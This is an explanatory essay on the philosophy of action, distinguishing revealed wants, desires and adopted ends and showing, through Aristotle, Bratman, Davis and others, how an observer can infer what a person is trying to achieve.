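# Wants, desires and adopted ends: how to infer what an agent is trying to achieve

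## What it means to want something, desire it or adopt it as an end

To infer an agent's aim is to work out, from what it does and says, what it is trying to bring about. Economists do this when they infer preferences from purchases, and juries do it when they ask whether a killer meant to kill. Computer scientists try to write programs that infer their users' aims. Most of the theory comes from the philosophy of action, which studies what it is to do something on purpose. The everyday word "want" causes confusion because it has several meanings. "She wants it" can mean that she is disposed to go and get something, that it attracts her, or that she has decided to achieve it, and speakers switch between these meanings without noticing.

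Suppose Joan buys a year's gym membership in January. She has resolved to get fit, but she also likes her evenings at home better than almost anything else in her week. The purchase shows that she will pay for access to a gym, but she is drawn to the sofa, and her goal is fitness, which she could get for free by running in the park. Someone who saw only the payment might guess correctly that she was after fitness, but a woman who liked the sauna, or whose husband had nagged her into joining, could have made the same payment. Joan spends most of her evenings at home, and economists who study gym contracts find plenty of members like her. Those evenings don't show that her resolution was insincere, since people do fail at things they have sincerely resolved to do.

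### Wanting as trying to get

Anscombe (1957) wrote in *Intention* that "the primitive sign of wanting is trying to get." This describes a revealed want, the least demanding of the notions an observer needs. A revealed want is what an agent's behavior shows it is disposed to get, regardless of what the agent feels or has decided. A cat at a closed door and Joan at the counter both have revealed wants.

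The definition refers to a disposition because an agent can want something without trying to get it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Desire* (2009) takes up Anscombe's remark with the case of Janet, who craves a yellow mango but has none in the house and won't go out to the shop. She is not trying to get a mango, but she would if it were more convenient. A disposition to act so as to bring about an outcome is too broad a standard for desire, though, because a woman who tends to stutter would then desire to stutter. The usual repair is to add belief: the agent must be disposed to take whatever actions it believes likely to produce the outcome. This helps with the stutter, but it means that an observer also has to know what the agent believes. If Janet walks to the fridge, that is evidence that she wants a mango only if she thinks there are mangoes in it.

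Even the repaired version counts some things as desires that aren't. The philosopher Dennis Stampe imagined a tennis player who believes that serving in a certain way will make him double-fault, and whose nerves make him serve that way. He fits the formula but plainly doesn't want to double-fault. Behavior like this, which a belief triggers without the agent pursuing anything, is worth ruling out before anyone records a revealed want.

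Gosling, in *Desirability Characterisations*, reads Anscombe's remark as concerned only with wanting that leads to an action or explains one, which leaves out idle longing. He adds that seeing something good in an option is not enough for wanting it in this sense. In his example, a diner thinks lobster is tasty but indigestible, and eats it for the taste. The diner grants that indigestion counts against the lobster, but this explains nothing about the meal. Likewise, Joan may sincerely agree that swimming would do her back good, but her agreement is not yet evidence that she wants to swim.

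In an older sense, to want something is to lack something one needs, as in "The Lord's my shepherd, I'll not want." Platts, in *The Object of Desire*, distinguishes wants of this kind from desires because we can ascribe such wants to things with no mental life. Hunter, in *Lacking, Needing, and Wanting*, argues instead that all wanting is lacking what one needs, and so is neither a psychological state nor a disposition to act. People seem to want things they don't need, such as a second scoop of ice cream, but Hunter replies that everybody needs a little joy at times and that ice cream can supply it. If Hunter is right, Joan may have wanted exercise for years before that January, even when the idea made her laugh, and a doctor would be better placed to find this out than anyone who watched what she did. Whether Joan wanted exercise in this sense is a reasonable question, but it is separate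 from the question of what she is trying to achieve.

### Two senses of "desire"

A desire, in the broadest use of the word, is a state of being drawn to something, which may or may not lead to action. Heathwood (2019), in *Which Desires Are Relevant to Well-Being?*, distinguishes two things that this covers, starting with another of Gosling's cases. A man who has worked indoors all morning longs for a walk in the country. Then a note arrives from an acquaintance who is deeply depressed and relies on him for company. He reluctantly visits the acquaintance, and says afterwards that he did not want to go. A critic might answer that nobody forced him, so he must have wanted the visit more than the walk. Both seem to be right, but they contradict each other unless "want" has two meanings, and Heathwood concludes that it does.

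The philosopher Wayne Davis gave the two meanings names in a paper of 1986, "The Two Senses of Desire." Appetitive desire is finding something appealing, or viewing the prospect of it with pleasure. Volitive desire is wanting something on balance, as the man with the note did want to visit his acquaintance. They have a good deal in common. Both tend to produce action and to bring pleasure when the agent gets the thing, and both spread from ends to means, so that someone who wants to be at the seaside comes to want the train that goes there. Davis's differences are these:

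- Only volitive desires rest on reasons and respond to judgments of value.
- Volitive desire is the better predictor of what a person will do, and appetitive desire the better predictor of what will please her.
- Whoever intends something has a volitive desire for it, but need not find it appealing.
- Appeal influences what a person wants on balance, while wanting something on balance does not make it appealing.

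It is safer to treat Davis's list as a set of tendencies. In Heathwood's Pig Slice case, you let a friend have the last piece of pizza although you badly want it yourself. Heathwood observes that if you felt strongly enough that taking it would be wrong, the slice would lose much of its appeal. A value judgment would then be weakening an appetite, which the list seems to exclude.

Volitive desire is close to revealed want, and Heathwood in effect treats them together as "behavioral desire." In this sense, nobody can voluntarily do what he has no desire to do, and the strength of a desire is defined by hypothetical choices. If someone is offered five options, the one she would take is by definition the one she most wants, and the one she would take if the first were removed comes second. This ranks her desires but doesn't measure the distances between them. The strength of an attraction is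 the degree to which the thing appeals to her, and it can differ greatly from the strength of her behavioral desire. In an example that Heathwood takes from Fred Feldman, Lois is walking round a museum when she overhears a visitor say how horrible it would be to be eaten by a dinosaur. She agrees but feels nothing much, even though she would pay more to avoid being eaten than for almost anything else she came to want that day.

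There is still some reason to distinguish volitive desire from revealed want. Warren Quinn imagined a man who is disposed to turn on any radio he sees is off. An observer would soon credit him with a reliable revealed want. But the man could give no reason for his disposition, so it is hard to count it as volitive in Davis's sense, and a playing radio need not appeal to him either. A revealed want is part of an observer's description of conduct, whereas a volitive desire is a state of the agent that conduct usually expresses. Plain "desire" is best kept for attraction, because choices most easily fail to show it.

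### Ends, means and side effects

An end is what someone acts in order to achieve. Alvarez (2008), in *Reasons, Desire and Intentional Actions*, offers a way to check whether a stated reason gives an end, which is to see whether it can be rephrased with "in order to". If a man says he ran because he wanted to catch the train, he ran in order to catch it, so catching it was his end. If he says he ran because he was late, he has given a reason but not an end, since he did not run in order to be late.

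Alvarez also points out that people do not turn everything they want into a goal. For example, a hungry patient may have to fast before an operation, and someone who would love to visit Rome may decide not to go because it will be too hot. An adopted end, then, is one that the agent has settled on and now plans and acts to achieve. Once agents adopt an end, they start looking for ways to achieve it. If I want my neighbours to turn their music down and make that my goal, I may knock on the wall or go round and ask.

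A means is anything an agent does or brings about for the sake of an end, including anything that partly makes up that end. Joan's gym membership is a means to getting fit, and so is a stronger heart, even though it is part of being fit. A side effect is an outcome that the agent causes, perhaps knowingly, but that is neither her end nor a means to it, such as the few pounds Joan adds to the gym's profits. In Anscombe's example, a man pumps water into a house, knowing that it will poison the people inside, and says that he didn't care about that and was only doing his job. If that is true, the poisoning is a side effect, but Anscombe goes on to ask whether a man can determine his intentions just by saying what they are.

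An intention is the state of being settled on an action or outcome. In Michael Bratman's influential account, this state guides the agent's later planning. An end is the object of such a state. The word "desire" can refer to either the state or its object, as Alvarez notes. When someone has an intense desire to see Everest, the desiring is intense, but when someone has an unattainable desire for an Olympic medal, the medal is what they cannot attain. Evidence that Joan's longing for fitness is strong therefore differs from evidence that she longs for fitness and not the sauna.

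### Where they come apart

| Mismatch | Case | What an observer would find |
|---|---|---|
| Wanted but not desired | Quinn's man with the radios, in Heathwood | He turns on every silent radio, with no enthusiasm for the result |
| Desired but not adopted | The person who would love to see Rome, in Alvarez | The idea still attracts, but no ticket and no plans |
| Adopted but not desired | A smoker who resolves to quit and craves cigarettes for a month, in Heathwood | He abstains all month and enjoys none of it |

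A strong desire is easy to mistake for an adopted end. *A Refutation of Anscombe's Thesis* describes another smoker, who wants to stop so desperately that they would welcome a stroke or a brain implant if it made them quit, but who lacks the resolve to do anything about it. In an interview, this smoker, who goes on smoking, may well sound more determined to quit than Heathwood's.

Few real cases are as clear-cut as those in the table. Heathwood concedes that, in the pizza case, most people take some pleasure in a friend's pleasure and would feel a little guilty if they grabbed the slice, so the generous choice has some appeal after all. An observer will more often see a mixture and have to judge how much each part contributes.

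### What each state predicts

Wanting something, desiring it and adopting it as an end can lead to different behaviour when conditions change, which is part of why the distinction matters. In settled conditions they often lead to the same behaviour, so a steady routine is poor evidence for telling them apart.

Suppose Joan goes to the gym every Tuesday until it closes for repairs in March. If we know only her revealed want, that she will pay a certain amount for a gym like this one, we can predict what she would do in similar circumstances, but very little about what she will do now. Her fondness for evenings at home suggests that she will be relieved and stay in. If she has adopted fitness as an end, she should look for another way to reach it, such as exercising in the park or skipping rope, even on some evenings when neither appeals to her.

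Or suppose that the gym stays open and a physiotherapist convinces her that her routine there is doing nothing for her fitness. On Davis's account, her resolve should respond to this, because volitive desires rest on reasons, but the sofa will be as inviting as before. Anscombe goes further and holds that nobody can do one thing to make another happen while accepting that the other won't happen if he does it. So if Joan believes the physiotherapist and carries on with the same routine, she is no longer doing it to get fit, even if that was her purpose in January.

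A single evening does not settle whether a woman wants to get fit. Davis claims only that volitive desire is the *better* indicator of action, and someone who has firmly resolved to get fit can still stay in when it rains.

### The order of work

The first step is to decide which state is meant. "Does Joan want to get fit?" could be about whether she would choose exercise over other uses of her time, whether the thought of being fit attracts her, or whether she has settled on getting fit. An observer who doesn't decide between these will tend to collect whatever evidence is easiest to get, usually purchases, and then use it to judge whether she has settled on getting fit.

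Revealed wants, desires and adopted ends call for different evidence. The evidence for a revealed want is the agent's choices, including what she takes when her favourite option is missing. For a desire, it is closer to the signs the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists for Nora, who desires tea: the thought of tea pleases her, her mind keeps going back to it, and she dislikes being without it. For an adopted end, it is the agent's plans and what she does when one fails.

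The same behaviour can serve different ends. Joan might go to the gym to get fit, to use the sauna or to stop her husband complaining, and watching her go on more ordinary days would do little to show which. It would help more to see what she does when the sauna is out of order, and when her husband is away and won't hear whether she went. If she keeps lifting weights in both cases, the sauna and her husband become much less likely explanations. She might still be going for the company, which we could test by seeing what she does when her friends stop coming.

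## How deliberation runs from an end to an action, and how to trace it back

If Joan lifts weights to get fit, she must have reasoned from the goal of being fit to lifting a particular dumbbell. Reasoning from an end to an action is called deliberation. An observer sees the action first and has to trace the deliberation back to the end. Aristotle described how deliberation works in three short chapters of the *Nicomachean Ethics*, in the fourth century BC, and philosophers still argue about what he meant.

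### Wish, deliberation and choice

Aristotle distinguishes wishing from choosing. We wish to be healthy, and we choose the things that will make us healthy. People can wish for the impossible, such as immortality, or for something they can't control, such as an athlete's victory. But Aristotle remarks in *Differentiating choosing from other things we do* that anyone who said he had chosen something impossible would seem silly. Choice also differs from appetite, because a person who lacks self-control acts on a desire and against his choice, while a self-controlled person does the reverse.

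We wish for what seems good to us, whether or not it is good. Aristotle, in *Do we wish for what is good or for what seems good?*, adds that most people go wrong because they take what is pleasant to be good. To work out a person's end, we should therefore ask what seemed good to that person, even if everyone else thinks it was a mistake.

Deliberation comes between the wish and the choice. In the chapter one edition titles *Choice is deliberate desire of things in our power*, Aristotle limits it to matters we can affect ourselves and whose outcome is uncertain. People deliberate about medicine, money-making and navigation, but not about the solstices or how to write the letters of the alphabet, and no Spartan deliberates about the best constitution for the Scythians.

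The next claim, which has caused most of the difficulty, is that we deliberate about how to achieve our ends and not about the ends themselves. A doctor takes the aim of healing for granted and asks how to achieve it. If he sees several ways, he looks for the easiest and best. If he sees only one, he asks how to bring it about, and then how to bring about whatever that requires, until he reaches something he can simply do. If he finds that a necessary step is impossible, he gives up. What our friends can do for us counts as within our power, since we set them to work. *We deliberate on what we can do*, an alternative translation of the same chapter, describes the agent as tracing "the chain of causes" back to himself.

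Aristotle compares deliberation to geometry. Someone who wants to construct a figure can imagine it finished, ask what would have to be in place before the last step, and keep working backward until she reaches a line she knows how to draw. She then starts her drawing with that line. Aristotle defines choice as deliberate desire for the step where deliberation stops, and the agent then acts by taking the steps in the opposite order.

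Aristotle's "wish" can mean either being attracted to a goal or adopting it. Price (2016), in *Choice and Action in Aristotle*, observes that Aristotle has no pair of terms to distinguish the two. On Price's reading, a wish sets off deliberation only once the agent provisionally intends to achieve the goal. The intention is provisional because the goal may turn out to be unachievable, or to require giving up too much.

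### A chain with a branch in it

Ruth, a country doctor, visits an old farmer in the evening and finds that he has pneumonia. She wants to make him well, and to do that she must clear the infection in his chest. The amoxicillin in her bag would be easiest, but he is allergic to penicillin. She could send him to the hospital forty miles away, as his daughter is begging her to do, but he dreads the place and Ruth thinks he can recover at home. Or she could give him doxycycline, a different antibiotic, which she doesn't have with her. She decides on the doxycycline and asks herself how to get it that night. The village pharmacist could bring it over, and she only needs to telephone to arrange that. She can do this without working anything else out, so she picks up the phone.

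The finished chain has five links. It starts with the phone call, which Ruth thought of last. She phones so that the pharmacist will come, the pharmacist comes so that the farmer can take doxycycline, he takes it to clear the infection, and she wants the infection cleared so that he will be well.

Now suppose that somebody who knows none of this tries to work out what Ruth is after, starting from the call.

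| What the observer learns | Some of the ends that still fit |
|---|---|
| Ruth phoned the pharmacist | Dinner with a friend, a complaint about a bill, medicine for somebody |
| She asked for doxycycline | Malaria tablets for her own holiday, a teenager's acne, an infection |
| The pharmacist took it to the farmer | Curing him, calming his daughter, covering herself against a complaint |
| She had decided against the hospital | Curing him, and sparing him the hospital |

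The phone call could serve almost any end, because deliberation continues until it reaches something the agent can do at will, and there are few such things. People telephone, walk, pay and talk for nearly every project, so chains that start from very different ends finish in the same few actions. An observer who sees only the last link has the part of the chain that least distinguishes Ruth from other people.

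Ruth's decision not to send him to the hospital is better evidence of her end than the phone call is. A doctor who mainly wanted to calm the daughter would have agreed to send him, and so, probably, would one who was worried about complaints. Her decision against amoxicillin is much weaker evidence, because the allergy would have ruled it out whatever her end was. A rejected option is good evidence when it would have served a rival end at least as well as the option the agent took.

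Rejected options are also the easiest part of deliberation to lose. Price pictures deliberation as a tree in which the agent follows a branch to a dead end, retreats, and tries another. He notes that only some of this survives in the reasoning that connects the act to the goal. If someone asks Ruth the next morning why she rang the pharmacist, she will probably give the five links and leave out the hospital.

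A chain can also correctly explain why someone acted even if it doesn't match what went through her head. In one of Aristotle's examples, a man who thinks that walks are good for people sets off on a walk without stopping to think that he is a person. Someone who acts on the spur of the moment may not have deliberated at all. Price thinks Aristotle would count such an act as intentional but not as chosen.

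### Means that make up the end

Translators usually have Aristotle say that we deliberate about "means", but his Greek phrase, literally things "toward" the end, is broader than the English word. Wiggins (1980), in *Deliberation and Practical Reason*, distinguishes two notions it covers. An instrumental means helps to cause the end, as a cloak keeps out the cold or a drug relieves pain. A constituent of an end is something whose existence already counts as achieving the end, in part or in full. Ruth's chain contains both. The doxycycline is an instrument, and the farmer would gladly do without it if he could recover some other way. Clearing the infection is a constituent of being well rather than a cause of being well later, because for a man with pneumonia it is most of what being well consists in.

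The same action can be a means to an end, a constituent of one, or an end in itself. Schmidtz (2008), in *Choosing Ends*, imagines waking up one morning with the goal of running two miles. He might want to run for its own sake, because it will make him healthy, or because he wants some aerobic exercise. In the last case the run is a constituent, since running two miles is already getting exercise. An observer would see the same run each time, but the runner would accept different substitutes for it. An exercise bike won't do if he wants to be out running, but if he only wants exercise, he can choose between the two by asking which is easier on his knees and whether the noise will wake the neighbours.

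Constituents of an end complicate the claim that we deliberate only about means. Someone planning a holiday may spend weeks deciding what a good holiday would be, and only an afternoon working out how to book it. If constituents count as "toward" the end, Aristotle allows her to deliberate about them, but then she seems to be deliberating about the end itself. Wiggins thinks most ordinary deliberation is like this. People start with a very vague description of something they want, such as a satisfying profession or an amusing evening, and look for the best specification of it, and they can't look for means until they have one.

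Cammack (2013), in *Aristotle's Denial of Deliberation about Ends*, objects that this makes Aristotle's distinction meaningless. If deciding what counts as the end is deliberation about things toward the end, it is hard to see what "deliberation about the end" could mean, or why Aristotle would have said in several works that we don't do it.

### Whether anyone deliberates about ends

The dispute matters beyond the reading of Aristotle because of instrumentalism, which Fehige (2001), in *Instrumentalism*, defines as the view that our choice of means can be more or less rational but our ends can't. If instrumentalists are right, an observer who has followed a chain up to its end can still ask what caused the agent to have that end, but shouldn't expect to find that the agent reached it by reasoning.

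Schmidtz's example of Kate is a good test of whether someone can deliberate about an end. As a teenager, Kate wants to do something with her life but has no idea what. She decides to become a surgeon, goes to medical school, and comes to pursue surgery for its own sake.

Aurel Kolnai, whose paper "Deliberation is of Ends" appeared in the early 1960s, would say that she did. But on Cammack's account, Kolnai's final position is milder than his title. The ends he has in mind, from buying a dress to winning an election, depend on deeper "themes" or "interests" that the agent already has. So Kate could weigh surgery against law as possible ends, but she would do so in light of something like an interest in being useful, which she would not be questioning at the time.

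For Wiggins, Kate's problem is that "a satisfying profession" is too vague to act on. She can't ask whether surgery would produce satisfaction, as she might ask of a drug, because she doesn't yet know what a satisfying working life would be for her. The worry is that she might as well toss a coin. Henry Richardson's dissertation, *Rational Deliberation of Ends* (1986), offers an answer by arguing that one should specify an end so that it fits best with all one's other ends. If Kate also wants children and a home near her mother, she might settle on day surgery at her local hospital, and she could defend that choice without showing that it was the best way to cause something else. The dissertation extends the idea to ends that people value solely for their own sake, and Richardson's later book (1994) likewise argues that we can determine our ends rationally.

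Schmidtz takes a different approach. He says the teenage Kate has a "maieutic" end (from the Greek for midwifery), meaning an end that one achieves by coming to have other ends. She wants to settle on a career, and she does so by choosing surgery. Schmidtz argues that this doesn't make surgery just a means to having a career, because a person's reasons for choosing an end can differ from her reasons for pursuing it. If Kate pursued surgery only for prestige and stopped caring about prestige, she would have no reason to carry on. But she achieves the goal of settling on a career once she chooses one, so her reasons for operating on people don't depend on still pursuing that goal. She may still value having a career, much as Schmidtz values his parked car without needing to chase it. He says it is an empirical question whether people really do come to pursue things for their own sake in this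 way.

Cammack reads Aristotle literally. On her reading, deliberation is one use of reason, concerned with practical matters in the agent's power. An agent's end in the strict sense is whatever her life as a whole is for, which for human beings is flourishing, and nature has fixed it. Kate can deliberate about whether to go into medicine, which might bring her knowledge, honour and wealth, but medicine is then her means to flourishing. Healing is the end of medicine whether or not Kate goes into it. She can also reflect on what flourishing is, but that is philosophy, and Aristotle uses other verbs for it. Cammack does not think that this makes ends irrational. In her view, practical reasoning must at some point reach something the agent did not choose, because otherwise everything she did would rest on a whim.

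Cammack's reading has a good deal of textual support. She says she knows of no ancient Greek text that mentions deliberating about flourishing. Her answer to Wiggins is less convincing. She takes him to mean that the agent must first define her terms, and points out that nobody can decide alone what "an amusing evening" means. But Kate may know what "a satisfying profession" means and still not know which profession would satisfy her.

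Some of the disagreement is also about the word "end". All of these philosophers can allow that Kate deliberated about becoming a surgeon. Cammack agrees that people deliberate about whether to go for a walk or buy a dress, but calls such things means from the agent's point of view. This usage would not help an observer much. If flourishing is the only real end, Kate and her brother in the bank have the same end, and it can't explain why one of them is in an operating theatre. It is more useful to stop a step or two earlier in the chain, at what each of them has settled on achieving.

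Schmidtz's distinction is also useful in practice. If an interviewer asks Kate at fifty why she is a surgeon, she may explain how she became one. Her account could be accurate and still leave out why she remains a surgeon.

### How wanting the end moves someone to the means

Ruth may not enjoy making phone calls. She wants her patient to be well, and it is not obvious how wanting that gets her to pick up a phone. Finlay discusses the same puzzle in *Motivation to the Means*, using the example of a thirsty man who feeds coins into a vending machine. Thomas Nagel had pointed out that thirst alone doesn't explain why the man puts in the coins. Even if we add his beliefs about vending machines, we still need to explain how the beliefs and the thirst combine to make him act.

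Finlay sets out some simple answers that appeal only to desire. Humans may be built so that a desire for an end and a belief about the means together move them directly to act. Or the desire and the belief may produce a new desire, to insert the coins, and this new desire moves them to act. This would fit Davis's observation that someone who wants to be at the seaside comes to want to take the train. Or everyone may have a standing desire to take the means to whatever else they desire, which natural selection could easily have favoured.

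Nagel and Christine Korsgaard object that such accounts make it an accident that we take the means to our ends. We can imagine a creature that works out how to get what it wants but isn't moved to do it, or one that is moved to do whatever it believes will thwart its desires. Something is clearly wrong with these creatures, and Nagel and Korsgaard think it is more than that their psychology differs from ours. On their view, a rational person can see that she ought to take the means to her ends, and seeing this is enough to move her without any desire.

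Donald Davidson's answer works for cases where the action and the end are the same thing. When a man flicks a switch to turn on the light, flicking the switch and turning on the light are one action under two descriptions, so his desire doesn't have to spread from one thing to another. But people also desire states of affairs, such as their children being happy, and nothing a parent does is identical with that.

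Finlay proposes that to desire something is to have some motivation towards making it so. To believe that an action is a means to it is to believe that the action would make it so, or help to. Someone who desires a soda therefore already has some motivation towards whatever he believes is the means of getting one, so the motivation doesn't have to be transferred from the end to the means. Other motivations may outweigh it, for instance if his only quarters are commemorative ones he prizes. The motivation may also never show in a person's actions. Finlay's example is Jason, who desires his brother's wife but is too decent ever to flirt with her. His desire might amount to no more than a moment's reluctance, which he despises, when he considers a job abroad.

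All this depends on Finlay's theory of desire, which not everyone shares. Fehige, for example, treats desires roughly as pleasant thoughts, and a thought could be very pleasant without motivating anyone to look for coins. Finlay's account seems to fit ends that people have adopted, or at least want on balance, better than it fits simple attraction.

Which account is right makes some difference to an observer. A man might go on hoarding money long after he has bought the house he was saving for. If the means can become the object of a separate desire, his desire for money might have outlasted his original end. If Finlay is right, he must have acquired some new end. Either way, an observer would be wrong to infer from the saving that he still wants a house.

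### Whether the end comes first

So far, the agent has started with an end and then looked for means. Bratman gives a similar account of intention, in which forming an intention ends one stretch of deliberation and the agent switches from reasoning about ends to reasoning about means. Once Ruth has decided to treat the farmer at home, she stops considering whether to do it and starts working out how.

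*Plans, Planning, and Intention*, an anonymised abstract for the 2026 conference of the European Society for Philosophy and Psychology, challenges this with ideas from reinforcement learning. In reinforcement learning, an agent tries actions, compares outcomes with what it expected, and uses the difference to revise its estimate of each action's value. In the model-based version, it also learns how likely each action is to lead from one situation to another, so it can simulate a series of actions before taking any of them. The abstract proposes that planning is simply this kind of simulation.

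Some of the evidence comes from experiments in which people's first choice affects which options they face next. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the left button leads to a red room 70 per cent of the time and otherwise to a blue one, while the right button does the opposite. The best option in the red room pays out 80 per cent of the time, and the best option in the blue room 20 per cent. The left button then gives a 0.7 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.62 chance of winning, and the right button a 0.3 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.2 = 0.38 chance. If the rooms swap payouts, someone who plans ahead should change buttons once she knows about the swap, even though the left button has usually paid off until then. According to the abstract, people's first choices often do reflect both the odds of reaching each room and what they can win there. They choose where to go and how to get there in a single calculation,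 rather than settling on an end before considering the means.

This shows less about ends than it might seem to, because the researcher in these experiments supplies the end, which is to win rewards, and the participants only decide how to pursue it. Bratman could also agree that Ruth weighs the hospital against the doxycycline, with all the odds, before she decides, because his claim is about what she does afterwards. Price already allows that an agent who is thinking through what a goal involves may start to wonder whether the goal is a good idea.

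Still, the objection is a good reason not to assume that the end always came first. People sometimes adopt an end because they have noticed an easy way to achieve it. A man may take up Italian because there is a class next door to his office. An observer who assumed that he first decided to learn Italian and then looked for a class would probably overestimate how much he cares about it.

### What to record

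For each link, an observer should write down what the agent did or planned to do, what it was for, and how she knows. If she heard Ruth ask for doxycycline but only guessed that it was for the farmer, her notes should show the difference, because any later estimate of how probable each possible end is will depend on it. It also helps to mark which links are constituents of the end. Ruth might replace the doxycycline with another drug without changing her end, but if she stopped trying to clear the infection and only kept the farmer comfortable, she would have a different end.

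The options an agent didn't take need more care, because the agent may soon forget them. The observer should list, preferably the same evening, the options Ruth considered and why she rejected each one. Options that never occurred to her belong in a separate list, because she can't have rejected the hospital for the farmer's sake if she didn't think of it.

Finally, the observer should note where the agent stops giving further answers to "what for?" Ruth can say at once why she rang the pharmacist and why the farmer needs the drug. Asked why she wants to make him well, she may just say that she is his doctor. Her deliberation probably started there, so making him well is the best candidate for her end that evening. If pressed, she may mention duty or a good life, which could be sincere and yet have played no part in what she did. The observer should record this as an answer to a later question.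 People also stop for other reasons, such as embarrassment about the next answer. If the farmer turns out to owe Ruth a lot of money, it would be worth asking her again.

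## How to tell an adopted end from a desire

Brian seems interested in asking Lisa to marry him. He talks it over with friends, writes about it in his diary, and glows whenever the subject comes up. Malle and Knobe (2001) use this example in *The Distinction between Desire and Intention* to introduce a common problem. Lisa can be fairly sure that Brian would like to marry her, but she can't tell whether he has decided to propose. Everything she has noticed is a sign of desire, like Nora's pleasure at the thought of tea. To find out whether he has adopted proposing as an end, she would do better to look at his decisions about other things, such as money, holidays and job offers.

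### What changes when someone settles on an end

Most modern accounts of the difference start from Bratman's book *Intention, Plans, and Practical Reason* (1987). For Bratman, forming an intention settles whether to act and leaves the agent to work out how, as Ruth's case showed. As long as Brian only wishes to propose, he can ask himself every evening whether he should, and his answer may depend on how the day went. Malle and Knobe describe a diner who hesitates between a hamburger and a slice of pizza and settles on the hamburger. When the waiter comes, she orders it without reconsidering the options. She could still change her mind if the waiter told her the hamburgers were bad today. Bratman holds that intentions resist reconsideration, but he allows that new information can be a good reason to reconsider.

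Once Brian has decided, he has to work out where to propose and how to pay for a ring. A man who merely likes the idea may daydream about the same things, so Lisa would learn more from seeing Brian visit a jeweller than from reading another page of the diary. Brian can have decided without having worked out every detail. Bratman thinks plans are usually partial, and a person can know where she will spend next summer without having any plans for next week.

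Intentions also have to be consistent with each other, whereas desires can conflict. A woman can want to go to a talk at three o'clock and also want to go running then without making a mistake, but Malle and Knobe point out that she makes one if she intends to do both. So if Brian has decided to propose to Lisa in June, he shouldn't also accept a place on an expedition that leaves in May. He might do so by oversight, so Lisa would need to know whether he had noticed the clash.

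For Kant, a person may be inclined toward an end, but it becomes his end only when he chooses it. Brian could therefore long for years to be married without making marriage his end. He could also make proposing his end while the idea mostly frightened him. Nobody can observe Brian making that choice, but Bratman's marks ought to follow if he has made it.

Binding themselves like this helps people plan, which would be harder if they did whatever they most wanted at each moment. Cheng, Zhao and colleagues (2023), in *Intention beyond desire*, compare two people you might arrange to have dinner with. One promises to be there, and the other says it will depend on how much he wants dinner and how much he hates the traffic. The first is easier to plan around, and people rely on their own future selves in the same way. Bratman adds that settling a question saves thought, since nobody can weigh everything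 afresh at every moment.

### How people draw the line

Malle and Knobe studied which clues people use to judge that someone has an intention and not just a desire. One clue is whether the attitude is about the person's own actions. In a sample of sentences from the press, "intend", "plan" and "decide" concerned the subject's own actions 98 per cent of the time, compared with 63 per cent for "want", "wish" and "hope". Aristotle distinguished choosing from wishing in much the same way.

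This looks like a problem for adopted ends, because the agent doesn't directly control many of them, such as the recovery of Ruth's patient. Castelfranchi (2014), in *For a science of layered mechanisms*, gets around it by dividing an intention into two layers, an aim and the actions planned to achieve it. If the aim is to be in Naples tomorrow, the actions might include going to the station and buying a ticket. The patient's recovery is Ruth's adopted end, and not just something she hopes for, because she has connected it to things she can do herself, like making a phone call.

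People also tell an intention from a desire by where it comes in someone's reasoning. Malle and Knobe gave students sentences with a missing verb and asked them to choose the best verb from a list. In one version, Carl wants to show his relatives that he is generous, "so he ___ to make a large charity donation", and 97 per cent chose "intend", "plan" or "decide". In another, Carl ___ to make the donation but doesn't know much about charities, and only 43 per cent chose one of those verbs. The students treated the conclusion of Carl's reasoning as an intention, and were readier to treat the donation as a desire when he was still thinking about it.

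Commitment is the clue that helps Lisa most. Malle and Knobe list three signs of it: investing early, giving up other opportunities, and inviting blame if one doesn't follow through. When a woman had already given notice, 84 per cent of the students chose an intention verb to describe her move to Europe. That fell to 41 per cent when the sentence said only that the move would be next year, and to 15 per cent when it was a childhood dream for "some day". Brian hasn't yet done much that would count, such as buying a ring, turning down the expedition or telling his mother.

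These results show how students understand the difference between desire and intention, but not whether the two are different kinds of mental state, since people might use two words for different degrees of the same thing. The signs of commitment can also mislead. A man may buy a ring on impulse and leave it in a drawer, and some people announce their plans mainly because they enjoy the congratulations.

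### Whether an intention is just a desire that has won

Petersson (2000), in *Belief & Desire*, argues that beliefs and desires are enough to explain everything people do on purpose. He builds on William Alston's proposal that an intention is an "executive" desire, one that has outweighed the desires immediately competing with it and will lead to movement if everything is working normally. On this view, Brian's decision to propose is just his old wish to propose, now controlling what he does. Petersson adds that the action needn't be visible at first, so Brian has already started if he is working out what to say.

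Alfred Mele objects that people can intend to do something other than what they are most strongly moved to do. He cites Walter Mischel's experiments, in which children said which of two snacks they liked better, then could either have the other one whenever they asked or wait for the one they preferred. Thinking about how delicious the food was made them more likely to give up waiting, even though they had preferred one snack because it was more delicious. Mele takes this as evidence that motivation can differ from judgement, and thinks a self-controlled child sticks to an intention based on judgement. Petersson replies that the children had only ranked the snacks, not compared a fairly good snack now with a better one later. Those who gave in may never have thought waiting was better, or may have changed their minds. He thinks a resolute child may just be one whose strongest desire lasts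 longer.

Donald Davidson raised another problem: people can intend to do something without yet doing anything about it. In Castelfranchi's example, it is the 17th of February and he has decided to go to Capri at Easter, but he is doing nothing to get there. Petersson holds that an intention never comes before the action, so he has to say that the action has somehow begun, if only in Castelfranchi's thoughts. This seems strained, because Castelfranchi could forget about Capri for a week and still intend to go. An observer could discover his intention by inviting him to Sicily for Easter and hearing him decline.

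Petersson's view does better with Gregory Kavka's toxin puzzle. A billionaire will pay you a fortune if, at a certain moment today, you intend to drink a toxin tomorrow that will make you ill for a day. You will get the money before it is time to drink, and you can keep it even if you don't drink. You would love to have the intention, but you know that tomorrow you will have no reason to drink, so it is hard to see how you could form it. On Petersson's view, intending to drink means already being on the way to drinking, and you can't think you are on the way if you are certain you won't drink. The puzzle also suggests that rewarding an end may not produce it. If Joan's husband paid her for resolving to get fit, whether or not she kept the resolution, he might only make her wish that she had resolved.

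Castelfranchi agrees with Petersson that an intention isn't a separate basic kind of mental state, but he considers it a goal in the last stage of processing rather than reducing it to a desire. The agent has judged that the goal is possible and won't come about by itself, has chosen it over competing goals, and has made sure that it fits her other intentions. She then plans for it and gives it priority over new goals. Castelfranchi accepts most of Bratman's marks of an intention but rejects his view that intentions are a separate basic kind of state. An observer can use those marks without settling that disagreement.

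Evidence could still help decide whether settling on something has effects beyond those of the desires that led to it, but Petersson's definitions make this hard to test. He holds that people act on their strongest desire, at least among desires that the same conditions would trigger, and that "Behaviour is the final measure of strength." Whether Brian proposes or loses his nerve, what he does is by definition what he most wanted to do, so neither outcome could count against the theory.

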